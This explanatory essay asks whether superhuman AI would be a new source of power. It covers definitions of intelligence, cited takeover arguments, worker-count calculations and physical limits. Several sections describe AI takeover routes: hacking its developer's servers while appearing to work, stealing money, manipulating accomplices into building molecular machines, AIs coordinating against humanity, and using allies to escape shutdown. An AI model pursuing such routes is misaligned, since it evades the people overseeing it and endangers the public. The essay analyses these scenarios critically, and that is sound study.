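# Superhuman AI as a new source of power over the future

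## What the claim says: intelligence, power and superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best individual humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system, but many of the largest AI organisations aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. Many people expect the systems that come after it to give unusual power to change the world to whoever directs them, or to the systems themselves. That expectation rests on three claims: that intelligence is a main source of power to shape outcomes, that superhuman AI would concentrate much of that power in few hands, and that the results could range from very good to catastrophic.

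"Intelligence", "power" and "superhuman" all have loose everyday meanings, so the claims need definitions before anyone can test them.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed various experts' definitions of human intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, animal or program, and an environment is whatever the agent acts on, including the task. Intelligence in this sense differs from knowledge, resources and authority. The authority of office, for example, lets a head of state achieve a great deal that a more intelligent citizen cannot.

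Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula. In their set-up the agent acts, receives an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), acts again, and so on. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this mould. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

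$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score is the agent's average performance over all environments in $E$, with simpler environments weighted more. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

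Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many tasks can't all get the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler tasks more weight because they regard using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. A sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

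The formula ranks easy cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else, so its score is very low. A crude program that only tallies which actions have been rewarded would score higher, because it picks up simple regularities almost anywhere. Harder cases are difficult to rank. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score, and Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well a human would do against some learning algorithms. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. The score depends on which idealised computer is used to measure the length of descriptions. And although almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, performance on those at or below 100 bits determines almost the entire score. This is a problem for an argument about power, because running a company or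 a country means acting in a complex environment.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still works as a measure when $E$ contains a narrower class of tasks. Someone then has to choose the class. The formula therefore defines "more intelligent" but doesn't specify how to find out whether one system is more intelligent than another. In practice, any claim that an AI is more intelligent than people rests on a finite set of tests that somebody selected.

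### Human-level, superhuman, superintelligent

Legg and Hutter are also among the fourteen contributors to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first released in June 2026 and since revised. The report treats intelligence as a continuum, along the lines of the 2007 score but without using the score literally, and marks off two regions on it.

The lower region is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be well above human level at many tasks, because current models already are, even though they lack generality.

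The upper region is artificial superintelligence, or ASI, which outperforms large organisations of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Genewein and colleagues ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The system should also need no more than about a tenth of that time. The imaginary experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Systems that excel in only one domain, such as AlphaGo (the board game Go) and AlphaFold (the structure of proteins), do not qualify.

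Superhuman AI, measured against the best individual human, lies between the two. The gap between it and superintelligence matters for power because organisations hold most of the world's power, and only the definition of superintelligence compares AI with them. The world already contains many brilliant individuals, and most of them are not in charge of anything. A superhuman system might still close the gap quickly, because people can copy software and speed it up, but that needs a separate argument. All of these definitions concern cognitive work and do not cover what a system owns, what it has permission to do or what machinery it can move. Genewein and colleagues head one passage with the statement that ASI is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

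### Power to and power over

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of power, and Bales applies the distinction to AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, while "power over" is the ability to make others act, or fail to act, as one wants.

Bales gives the example of a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The cure makes her rich, and wealth helps with nearly any goal, so her "power to" grows. She doesn't have to command anyone to gain it, and nobody has to lose out. Her patients gain "power to" as well, since healthy people can do more than sick ones.

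"Power over" can be benign. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others. Domination always has a loser, because someone has to be dominated, while "power to" doesn't require anyone to lose.

This distinction matters because a common argument confuses the two kinds of power. It says that AI will gain enormous power, that whatever power one party gains another loses, and that humans will therefore lose power. The argument fails because its first premise is about power to, while its second holds only for domination. Bales thinks it can be repaired by showing how growing power to might end in a loss for others. An AI system could take limited resources such as land, use its abilities to gain control over people, or remake the world in ways that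 leave less room for human lives. In the last case it would resemble someone who poisons a forest and so decides matters for people he never meets. Whether any of this would happen is an empirical question. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting AI that strong is speculative. Bales writes mainly about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the distinction applies equally to a company or government that directs them.

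Four more terms recur in the debate. Compute is the hardware, or the number of calculations, that developers use to train and run AI. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals combined.

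### Three claims that can come apart

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't make it trivially true that intelligence is a main way of shaping outcomes. The definition averages over a vast range of environments, and people live in only one, where more intelligence need not achieve more. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does, so the most and least intelligent agents do equally well. They also imagine a game in which a stranger lays out twenty banknotes and offers them one at a time. An intelligent player soon learns to answer "yes" to each offer, and is shot for accepting the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Intelligence consists in choosing what is likely to work given what one knows, and such choices can still fail.

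So the claim is a substantive one about how much more an agent gets done in the actual world as its intelligence rises while its knowledge, resources and authority stay the same. The increase could be large for designing software and very small for making crops ripen.

The claim that superhuman AI would put this source of power in few hands is about ownership and access: who has the compute, whether developers publish their models, and how far ahead the leader is. If alignment fails, AIs might hold the power instead of humans. The claim that results could range from very good to catastrophic is about the spread of possible outcomes, regardless of what causes them.

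Any one of the three could be true without the other two. For example, intelligence might be a great source of power, while open-weight models and cheap hardware put superhuman AI within reach of hospitals, small firms and every government. Everyone's "power to" would then grow, but no one would pull ahead. If the many users also kept one another in check, life might improve steadily, with little chance of either paradise or disaster.

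If two companies owned every superhuman AI system in the world, but clinical trials, planning permission and the supply of steel still set the pace of change, those companies would have sole control of systems that had rather little effect on the world.

Very good or very bad outcomes could also arrive without one main source of power or a small group that controls it. Bales mentions that people could deploy AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand and steer, without anyone seizing power. Genewein and colleagues describe Cognitive Industrialization, in which the cognitive work that AI can do today becomes a cheap commodity. They find some degree of it highly plausible even if the best systems stop improving, with effects on jobs, education and politics. In both cases, the outcome would result from the amount of work AI does rather than from superior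 intelligence.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. A machine proof of an old conjecture is some evidence of what intelligence can do, but not of who will own it. Similarly, a sceptic who shows that slow physical experiments hold AI back has not shown whether its benefits will be shared. Genewein and colleagues also allow for Narayanan and Kapoor's more deflationary view that AI is a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt to. That view mainly denies that the outcome will be extremely good or extremely bad, and it is compatible with a very concentrated industry.

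### Where AI stands, and what can count as evidence

As of late November 2026, the best AI systems are better than people at some cognitive work and worse than a competent employee at other work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads a much-cited index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that his company's rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The commentator Zvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but finds the model bad at working out what its user wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Still, progress is fast and may be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates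 AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI now helps with the research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). None of these systems is superhuman AI as defined above, let alone superintelligence.

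The evidence on the three claims is therefore indirect. Theoretical work derives what greater intelligence would bring under stated assumptions, and what physics and mathematics rule out for any agent. Other species, past conquests and inventions, and differences between people show what intelligence has done so far, though over a much narrower range than the one at issue. Economic models estimate effects on growth and wages, but the estimates are only as reliable as their inputs. Controlled tests measure what existing systems do on chosen tasks, while records of AI in use show what has changed outside the laboratory and who controls the AI. Work on a future with superhuman AI includes analyses of who would hold power, scenarios of how things might go well or badly, and surveys. Surveys are good evidence of what their respondents expect, but their value as forecasts depends on how well such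 people have forecast before.

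## The theoretical argument that greater intelligence brings greater power

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves open how much more an agent achieves in the real world as its intelligence rises. Several writers have argued, mostly from general principles, that it achieves far more. Their arguments can be combined into one with five premises and a conclusion.

1. A more intelligent agent predicts the results of its actions better and finds plans that other agents miss.
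2. Invention consists largely of prediction and planning, so the agent develops better technology, and develops it sooner.
3. Better plans and better technology bring in resources such as money, energy, materials and computers.
4. Technology and resources give the agent influence over others, whom it can persuade, pay, outcompete or force.
5. The agent can spend some of its gains on becoming more intelligent, or on running more copies of itself, and then repeat the process.

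So an agent much more intelligent than people could become much more powerful than people.

Better planning, technology and resources all increase the agent's "power to". The agent has "power over" only if it gains influence over others, and it could stop before that point, as Bales's researcher with the cancer cure does.

### Where the premises come from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that intelligence feeds back into more intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent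 machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper's abstract nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains from the intelligence it uses to improve itself. Two invented cases show why this matters. If every redesign makes a machine 10% better, fifty redesigns make it about 117 times as good. If the first redesign adds 10% and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine never gets more than about 21% better. Both machines fit Good's description of a machine that designs better ones.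 Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems such growth typically slows long before it becomes extreme. They add that nobody knows where the slowdown would come for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the claim that the ability to plan leads to technology. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom. Their fingers were too weak to cut stone and far too big to handle DNA, yet people now do both, because they made tools and used those to make better tools. Anyone who judged early humans by what their hands could do directly would have ruled out nearly everything people later did. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they assume an AI can do nothing interesting over the internet until somebody builds it a robot body.

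Nick Bostrom put the case for technology more strongly in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, writing that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, adding a great deal of intelligence should speed up almost everything. It would achieve much less if experiments, materials or institutions set the pace instead, and there is a large disagreement about which of these is the case. His 2014 book of the same name adds the premise about influence, comparing humanity's position beside a superintelligent machine with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

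The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the inference in a review of the book. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group, quotes the review. Davis accepts that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity came with a spectacular gain in human power, but he argues that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks whether an AI might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain, but it doesn't control the mouse's world. His objection doesn't rule out the premises, but it means that a large gain in intelligence isn't certain to bring a large gain in power.

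Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* uses the comparison with other species to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous. Ngo's "second species" argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will as a result gain control of humanity's future. Only the last premise is about power. Ngo says he is most confident in the first premise, and next most confident that the AIs will gain control if people build them and their goals conflict with human ones. He thinks the likelihood of this depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. Carlsmith, a philosopher, likes the argument as a two-sentence summary of AI risk but calls it "very far from airtight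 logic".

Ngo also points out that the five premises leave out motivation. Humans succeeded because of a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence, and without that drive they "wouldn't have gotten anywhere". An AI that answers questions brilliantly but wants nothing would not try to gather resources. The argument therefore needs a further premise about motivation if the AI acts on its own, but not if a company or government directs it and supplies the ambition.

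### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom describes what a superintelligence could do by listing six tasks that matter to an agent that wants to shape the world, rather than by using a scale such as IQ. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we wouldn't know what it could achieve, or even whether it had the general intelligence of a normal adult. *Superintelligence 8* explains that to have a "superpower" at one of the six tasks, a system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

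| Superpower | What the system is good at | How it could obtain the others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | It builds whatever skills it lacks |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition | It finds a plan that ends with more intelligence, for example by getting programmers to concentrate on improving it |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | It recruits researchers, funders and officials who provide what it lacks |
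| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | It steals computing hardware and money, which it can use for research |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | It invents things to use or sell, from better computers to surveillance systems and weapons |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that people pay for | It earns money and buys hardware, services and influence |

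Bostrom spells out the routes from intelligence amplification and strategizing. The other routes follow from the uses that he gives for each skill.

He thinks one superpower may be enough because a system could use it to acquire others. He distinguishes between skills in a system's direct reach, which it already has, and skills in its indirect reach, which it can acquire using what it has. A program that is very good at AI research but bad at dealing with people can write itself a module for social skills. The stereotype of the clever but awkward machine might therefore fit an early system but not a later one.

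This works best when the agent has no opponents. Bostrom argues that if such an agent is patient, well coordinated and above some fairly low threshold of ability, its starting mix of skills hardly matters, because it has time to acquire the rest. He thinks humanity might already be above that threshold if it were that well coordinated. When an agent has opponents, the outcome depends on how its abilities compare with theirs. For example, a system that steals money to pay for research has to finish the research before the bank and the police catch it.

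Bostrom is unsure whether a system with only one or two of the six abilities could exist for long. A specialised engineering AI might need to interpret vague requests, cope with unexpected bugs and procure materials. An AI that could do all this would have most of the abilities of a general mind. But a huge collection of human-like minds might be enormously productive yet poor at strategy.

Bostrom's definition of a superpower makes the step from one to the rest easier than it looks. A system that outearns the rest of the world combined can hire strategists and buy computers. The hard part is getting the first superpower. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires far less than outperforming the rest of civilisation combined, so a system could meet it and have none of Bostrom's six superpowers.

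### Advantages of digital minds

Another objection, raised by one participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, is that humans may have become powerful mainly through better ways to store and pass on information, rather than through general intelligence. If so, a machine that only reasoned better than people might gain less power than Bostrom expects. But digital systems are extremely good at passing on information.

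Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, including speed and memory. Input and output are fast, and current language models can take in several books in seconds. This speed helps in the physical world only if someone connects the system to suitable sensors and machinery. Internal processing is also fast, and developers can increase it by speeding up each chain of reasoning or by running more chains in parallel. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.

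The other three advantages come from an AI being software. An AI can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running, so it can survive the failure of one machine and improve by moving to a better one. People can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, then pause the copies, restart them or restore them from a backup. The copies can also pool what they learn. If they are similar enough, they can share the changes that training makes to their parameters, without putting anything into words.

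To get a thousand good surgeons, a country has to train a thousand people, each for many years. With software, a developer could train one specialist system on many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience and then run a thousand copies. For some decisions, though, a system can't learn enough from a record of what another system did, so it has to act and see what happens.

All six advantages grow as computers improve. People also benefit from better computers, but their brains stay the same. Genewein and colleagues also name some disadvantages of digital systems. These systems have to convert signals whenever they deal with physical equipment, and computing with continuous physical quantities could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also describe N. Lawrence's argument that a narrow communication channel can be useful. People can communicate only a small fraction of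 what they think, so they have to form compact ideas about the world and one another. A machine that can send everything may never need such ideas and may not develop them. Training on human writing seems to provide them to some degree, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

### Better thinking, more thinkers and faster thinkers

None of the six advantages requires an AI to have better ideas than a person. Exact copying produces many workers of the same quality, and faster processing makes each worker quicker. An AI could therefore gain power from the quality of its thought or from its quantity and speed, and the two possibilities need different evidence.

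Adding workers also has a different effect from making one worker faster. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people who search separately find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra workers help most with jobs that split into independent parts, such as testing thousands of candidate drugs in simulation, and least when each step depends on the result of the last.

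In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated against it. He sets aside whether they would want to.

His calculation starts from the fact that training an AI takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. He assumes that an AI is built around 2036 that can do anything a remote worker can do at a computer. He also assumes that training it takes $10^{30}$ operations and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second, both loosely based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. With the compute used for training, the developer could then run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and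 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky regards this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of them were geniuses.

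The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that AIs would be united. The world's working-age population numbers several billion and doesn't dominate anyone, because its members want different things. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would balance one another, and replies that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans matter more. His reply holds if AIs everywhere side with one another against people, but if they side with their various owners, the total is no more meaningful than the total number of soldiers in the world.

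### How many workers could one training run provide?

The same calculation works for a much smaller training run. The inputs here are illustrative round numbers, and do not describe any particular system. Suppose that a developer spends $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations on training over 100 days. The number of AI workers that the same hardware can run at once is

$$N = \frac{C}{T} \cdot \frac{u}{c\,r}$$

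Here $C$ is the number of operations in training and $T$ is the length of training in seconds. Running a model means generating tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes $c$ operations, each worker generates $r$ tokens per second, and $u$ is the hardware's speed when it runs the model, as a fraction of its speed in training.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performs about $5.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. At $10^{12}$ operations per token, it generates 58 million tokens a second. If each worker needs 10 tokens a second, or about seven English words, the hardware runs about 5.8 million workers at full utilisation ($u = 1$). Because these workers run around the clock, they put in as many hours as about 24 million people working 40-hour weeks.

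The figure moves a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Workers at once |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.8 million |
| Hardware runs at 30% of its training speed | 1.7 million |
| Ten times as many operations per token | 580,000 |
| 100 tokens a second per worker | 580,000 |
| 30% speed, ten times the operations per token and 100 tokens a second | 17,000 |
| A tenth as many operations per token | 58 million |
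| A tenth as many operations per token and ten times the hardware | 580 million |

The plausible range thus runs from a large company to a large country. The less favourable assumptions are reasonable. Hardware is usually less efficient at generating text than at training a model, and a system that reasons at length may need many tokens to make one useful decision. Karnofsky assumes 2,000 times as much training compute as the starting case and ten times as much compute per worker, so he gets about 200 times as many years of work.

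The number of AI workers would grow over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed AI task by a factor of about three each year. After two years, the hardware that ran 5.8 million workers could run about 52 million of the same quality. They also find that effective compute, which combines growth in hardware, spending and algorithms, has been rising about tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, there would be enough compute to run about 10 billion AI instances for every one that can run today, which is more than the human population. They warn that the count would be lower if more advanced systems each need much more compute, or if developers use much of it for research.

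In all these figures, a "worker" is anything that generates tokens at the chosen rate, whether or not it can do a person's job. The models in Hong's trial could not. Exact copies also share the same weaknesses. When one person in a large organisation overlooks a problem, a colleague with a different background may spot it, but a million copies of one system may all overlook it. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the copies' instructions and training, but they then lose some of the benefit of pooled learning.

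### From solving problems to commanding resources

The weakest step in the argument is from solving problems to controlling resources. An AI can plan and invent largely inside a computer, but land, factories, chips and bank balances already belong to somebody, and laws, locks and armies protect them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument, states the premise that a superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. Greater intelligence supplies the cognitive means by definition, but proponents of the argument have to explain where the physical means would come from.

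Yudkowsky replies that early humans had the same problem. They had to invent money, which works only among those who believe in it: "Bees won't sell you honey if you offer them an electronic funds transfer." This shows that intelligence can create resources where none existed. But humans took a very long time to do this, and no more powerful species owned the land they settled. An AI would start in a world where people already own nearly everything. That world also has wages, markets and delivery firms, so the AI could buy much of what early humans had to make.

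Paid work is the simplest way for AIs to turn intelligence into power. Karnofsky expects many AIs to have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders, and thinks that together they might build an economy at least as large as the human one. But the pay goes to whoever runs the AI, unless the AI controls an account, and large numbers of copies drive down the price of what they sell, as in Genewein and colleagues' Cognitive Industrialization. An AI might avoid this fall in price by doing something no rival could do, such as trading far better than anyone else. Financial wealth lasts only as long as other people honour it, though, and a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* doubts that the AI's success would last, because people would close the stock markets before they let a single trader own so much.

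A system that is very good at hacking could take money and computing power without anyone's consent. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could exploit security holes in their own company's servers and appear to be hard at work for the company while pursuing their own plans. But victims can freeze accounts, repair software and disconnect machines, so theft has to stay hidden or happen quickly.

A superintelligence could persuade people to do physical work for it. Bostrom argues that it would need very little of this help to begin with, and that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough. He retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins with special properties, orders the matching DNA from a commercial laboratory by email, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom notes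 that finding a gullible person takes only human skill, since fraudsters do it every day. The scenario depends much more on whether such a machine is physically possible, and on whether anyone could design it correctly without years of failed experiments. Bostrom offers it only as an illustration and expects a superintelligence to find a better plan. That makes his general claim hard to test, because showing that this plan would fail doesn't rule out a better one that is still unknown.

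Karnofsky also imagines AIs recruiting human allies without deceiving them. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, in return for money, valuable inventions or the promise of good treatment later. He uses this scenario to answer the objection that humans could simply switch the machines off. Servers in a building that a person legally owns are hard to identify as a threat. If the servers multiplied and the AIs there acquired weapons, other people might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

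He thinks it more likely that people would give AIs most of their power without being asked. Companies would run AIs in huge numbers because it was profitable, consult them on major decisions, and let them operate vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs would then control resources because their owners had put them in charge. This is a more convincing answer than theft or molecular machines, because it requires only that people keep doing what is profitable. It also leaves people many chances to stop, and owners can try to take back the control they have delegated.

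A company or government that directs a superhuman AI can turn intelligence into power much more easily than an AI acting alone. The company or government already has bank accounts, staff, buildings and legal authority, so it can act on a good plan immediately. An AI acting alone would first have to obtain all of these from people who might be trying to stop it.

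## Theoretical limits on what intelligence can achieve

A company or government that directed a superintelligence still could not do many things. Genewein and colleagues list six limits to support their statement that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. All six apply to any agent, however intelligent and whoever directs it.

| Limit | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
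| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light. Computing costs energy, and a given amount of matter can compute only so fast and store only so much. | The ceilings are far above human ability. |
| Real time | The world runs at its own speed. An agent has to wait for the results of any experiment it can't simulate precisely enough, such as one on an organism or an economy. | Simulation can replace some experiments, and others can run side by side. |
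| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy. The rest take time, energy and materials to build. | Better tools build faster. |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision and no agent observes everything, which limits both prediction and control. | Better instruments help, and so does frequent correction. |
| Complexity | Some problems appear to need more computation than any realistic computer could supply for the hardest cases. | Approximate answers are often good and far cheaper. |
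| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. | Many particular cases are easy. |

The physical limits on intelligence are very high. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second at that minimum. Karnofsky's hypothetical AI workers each need $10^{14}$ operations a second, so even if every operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts could in principle run some 70,000 of them. Real hardware may never come close to this efficiency, but physics does not limit intelligence to near the human level. The speed of light is also a minor constraint on Earth, since a signal can reach the other side of the planet in about a fifteenth of a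 second.

A machine can be far better than people at a problem that is too complex for either to solve exactly. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) counts about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns in a game of chess, which gives some $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. No computer can search them all, yet chess programs beat every human. Genewein and colleagues point out that progress comes from searching more efficiently than by brute force, for example by learning to estimate which positions are promising.

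The list also leaves most practical questions open. Genewein and colleagues admit that it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

### Predicting a chaotic system and controlling it

The limit on prediction is easiest to see in a chaotic system such as the weather, where tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. If errors double every $D$ days, a forecast stays useful for

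$$t = D \log_2 \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

days, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the first measurements and $E$ is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. Take two days as a round number for the doubling time. Measurements a million times more precise then allow about 20 more doublings, because $2^{20}$ is about a million, and so add only about 40 days. To see a further year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about $10^{55}$ times as precise. Greater intelligence can improve the model and get more out of the same measurements, but it doesn't change how fast the errors grow.

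An agent can often control a system it can't predict, though. Suppose it measures the system once a day and pushes it back to within a small distance of the state it wants. The deviation grows by about 41% before the next push, so it stays within about 1.41 times that distance for as long as the agent keeps correcting it. The agent never needs to look more than a day ahead. Living things do this all the time. A bacterium can find food without predicting where it will be. Heylighen describes how it changes direction whenever food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, until it is heading the right way.

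To control a system, an agent needs sensors that detect deviations early and a means of correcting them that is strong and fast enough. Nobody has such means for the atmosphere as a whole. But a farmer who can't forecast or steer the weather can still build a greenhouse, and a more intelligent agent should be better at finding ways to do without a forecast.

An AI might be able to dominate a human society even though societies are hard to predict. Rulers have held on to power for decades without being able to forecast much about their countries, because they could watch for trouble and react. They also restricted what people could do, a direct form of "power over" them that made their behavior more predictable.

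### Marginal returns to intelligence

Most useful problems lie well inside the absolute limits, where the question is how much extra intelligence would help. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests thinking about this in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with a little more labour, land or capital, and Amodei asks the same question about intelligence. The returns are low wherever something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains almost nothing by hiring more pilots.

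Amodei names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and one experiment often has to finish before the next can start. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are intrinsically complex, and Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity only slightly further ahead than people can now. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which he thinks held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth limit is physical law.

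The need for data is simple to put into numbers. To compare death rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in a clinical trial, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

patients. If a drug lowers the death rate from 10% to 9%, that is about 13,500 patients per group. The number is so large because chance plays a big part in who lives and who dies, and a superintelligent statistician running the same trial would need about as many. Even an ideal learner needs evidence. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, makes the fewest mistakes in prediction on average over all computable environments, as Genewein and colleagues explain, but it still makes some.

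However, a more intelligent agent might run a smaller trial. If it worked out from the biology that the drug halves the death rate in one type of patient, from 10% to 5%, it could test the drug on only those patients, with about 430 in each arm. This would reduce the data needed for the trial by about 97%, but it works only if such patients exist and the agent has enough data to identify them.

Amodei thinks that most of the five limits on intelligence he identifies weaken over time, and that only physical law is absolute. At first the other limits slow intelligence down, but later it can find laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, build instruments that collect the missing data, or improve clinical trials. He therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world almost at once and the idea that it would hardly change it, and his forecast of the benefits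 depends on this middle position. But the concept of marginal returns doesn't determine how large the returns to intelligence are in any field, and Amodei's estimates are largely informed guesses by someone whose company sells AI.

### The case for diminishing returns

More compute greatly improves results in chess, coding and proving theorems, where the problem is well defined, but Heylighen expects the returns to fall quickly elsewhere. Most decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems and other systems whose future is uncertain, and an agent soon runs out of reliable information about them. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can predict from them who will commit a particular crime and when, because the data it would need on people's feelings and circumstances don't exist.

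He is probably right that a superintelligence would be only modestly better than experts at many such predictions. A modest advantage can still be very valuable to an agent that can use it often. Someone who makes 10,000 independent bets at even odds, and is right 51% of the time, has about a 98% chance of coming out ahead. Real bets are seldom independent and opponents adapt, so the gain would be smaller in practice. But an AI that runs as thousands of copies can look for far more opportunities than a person can.

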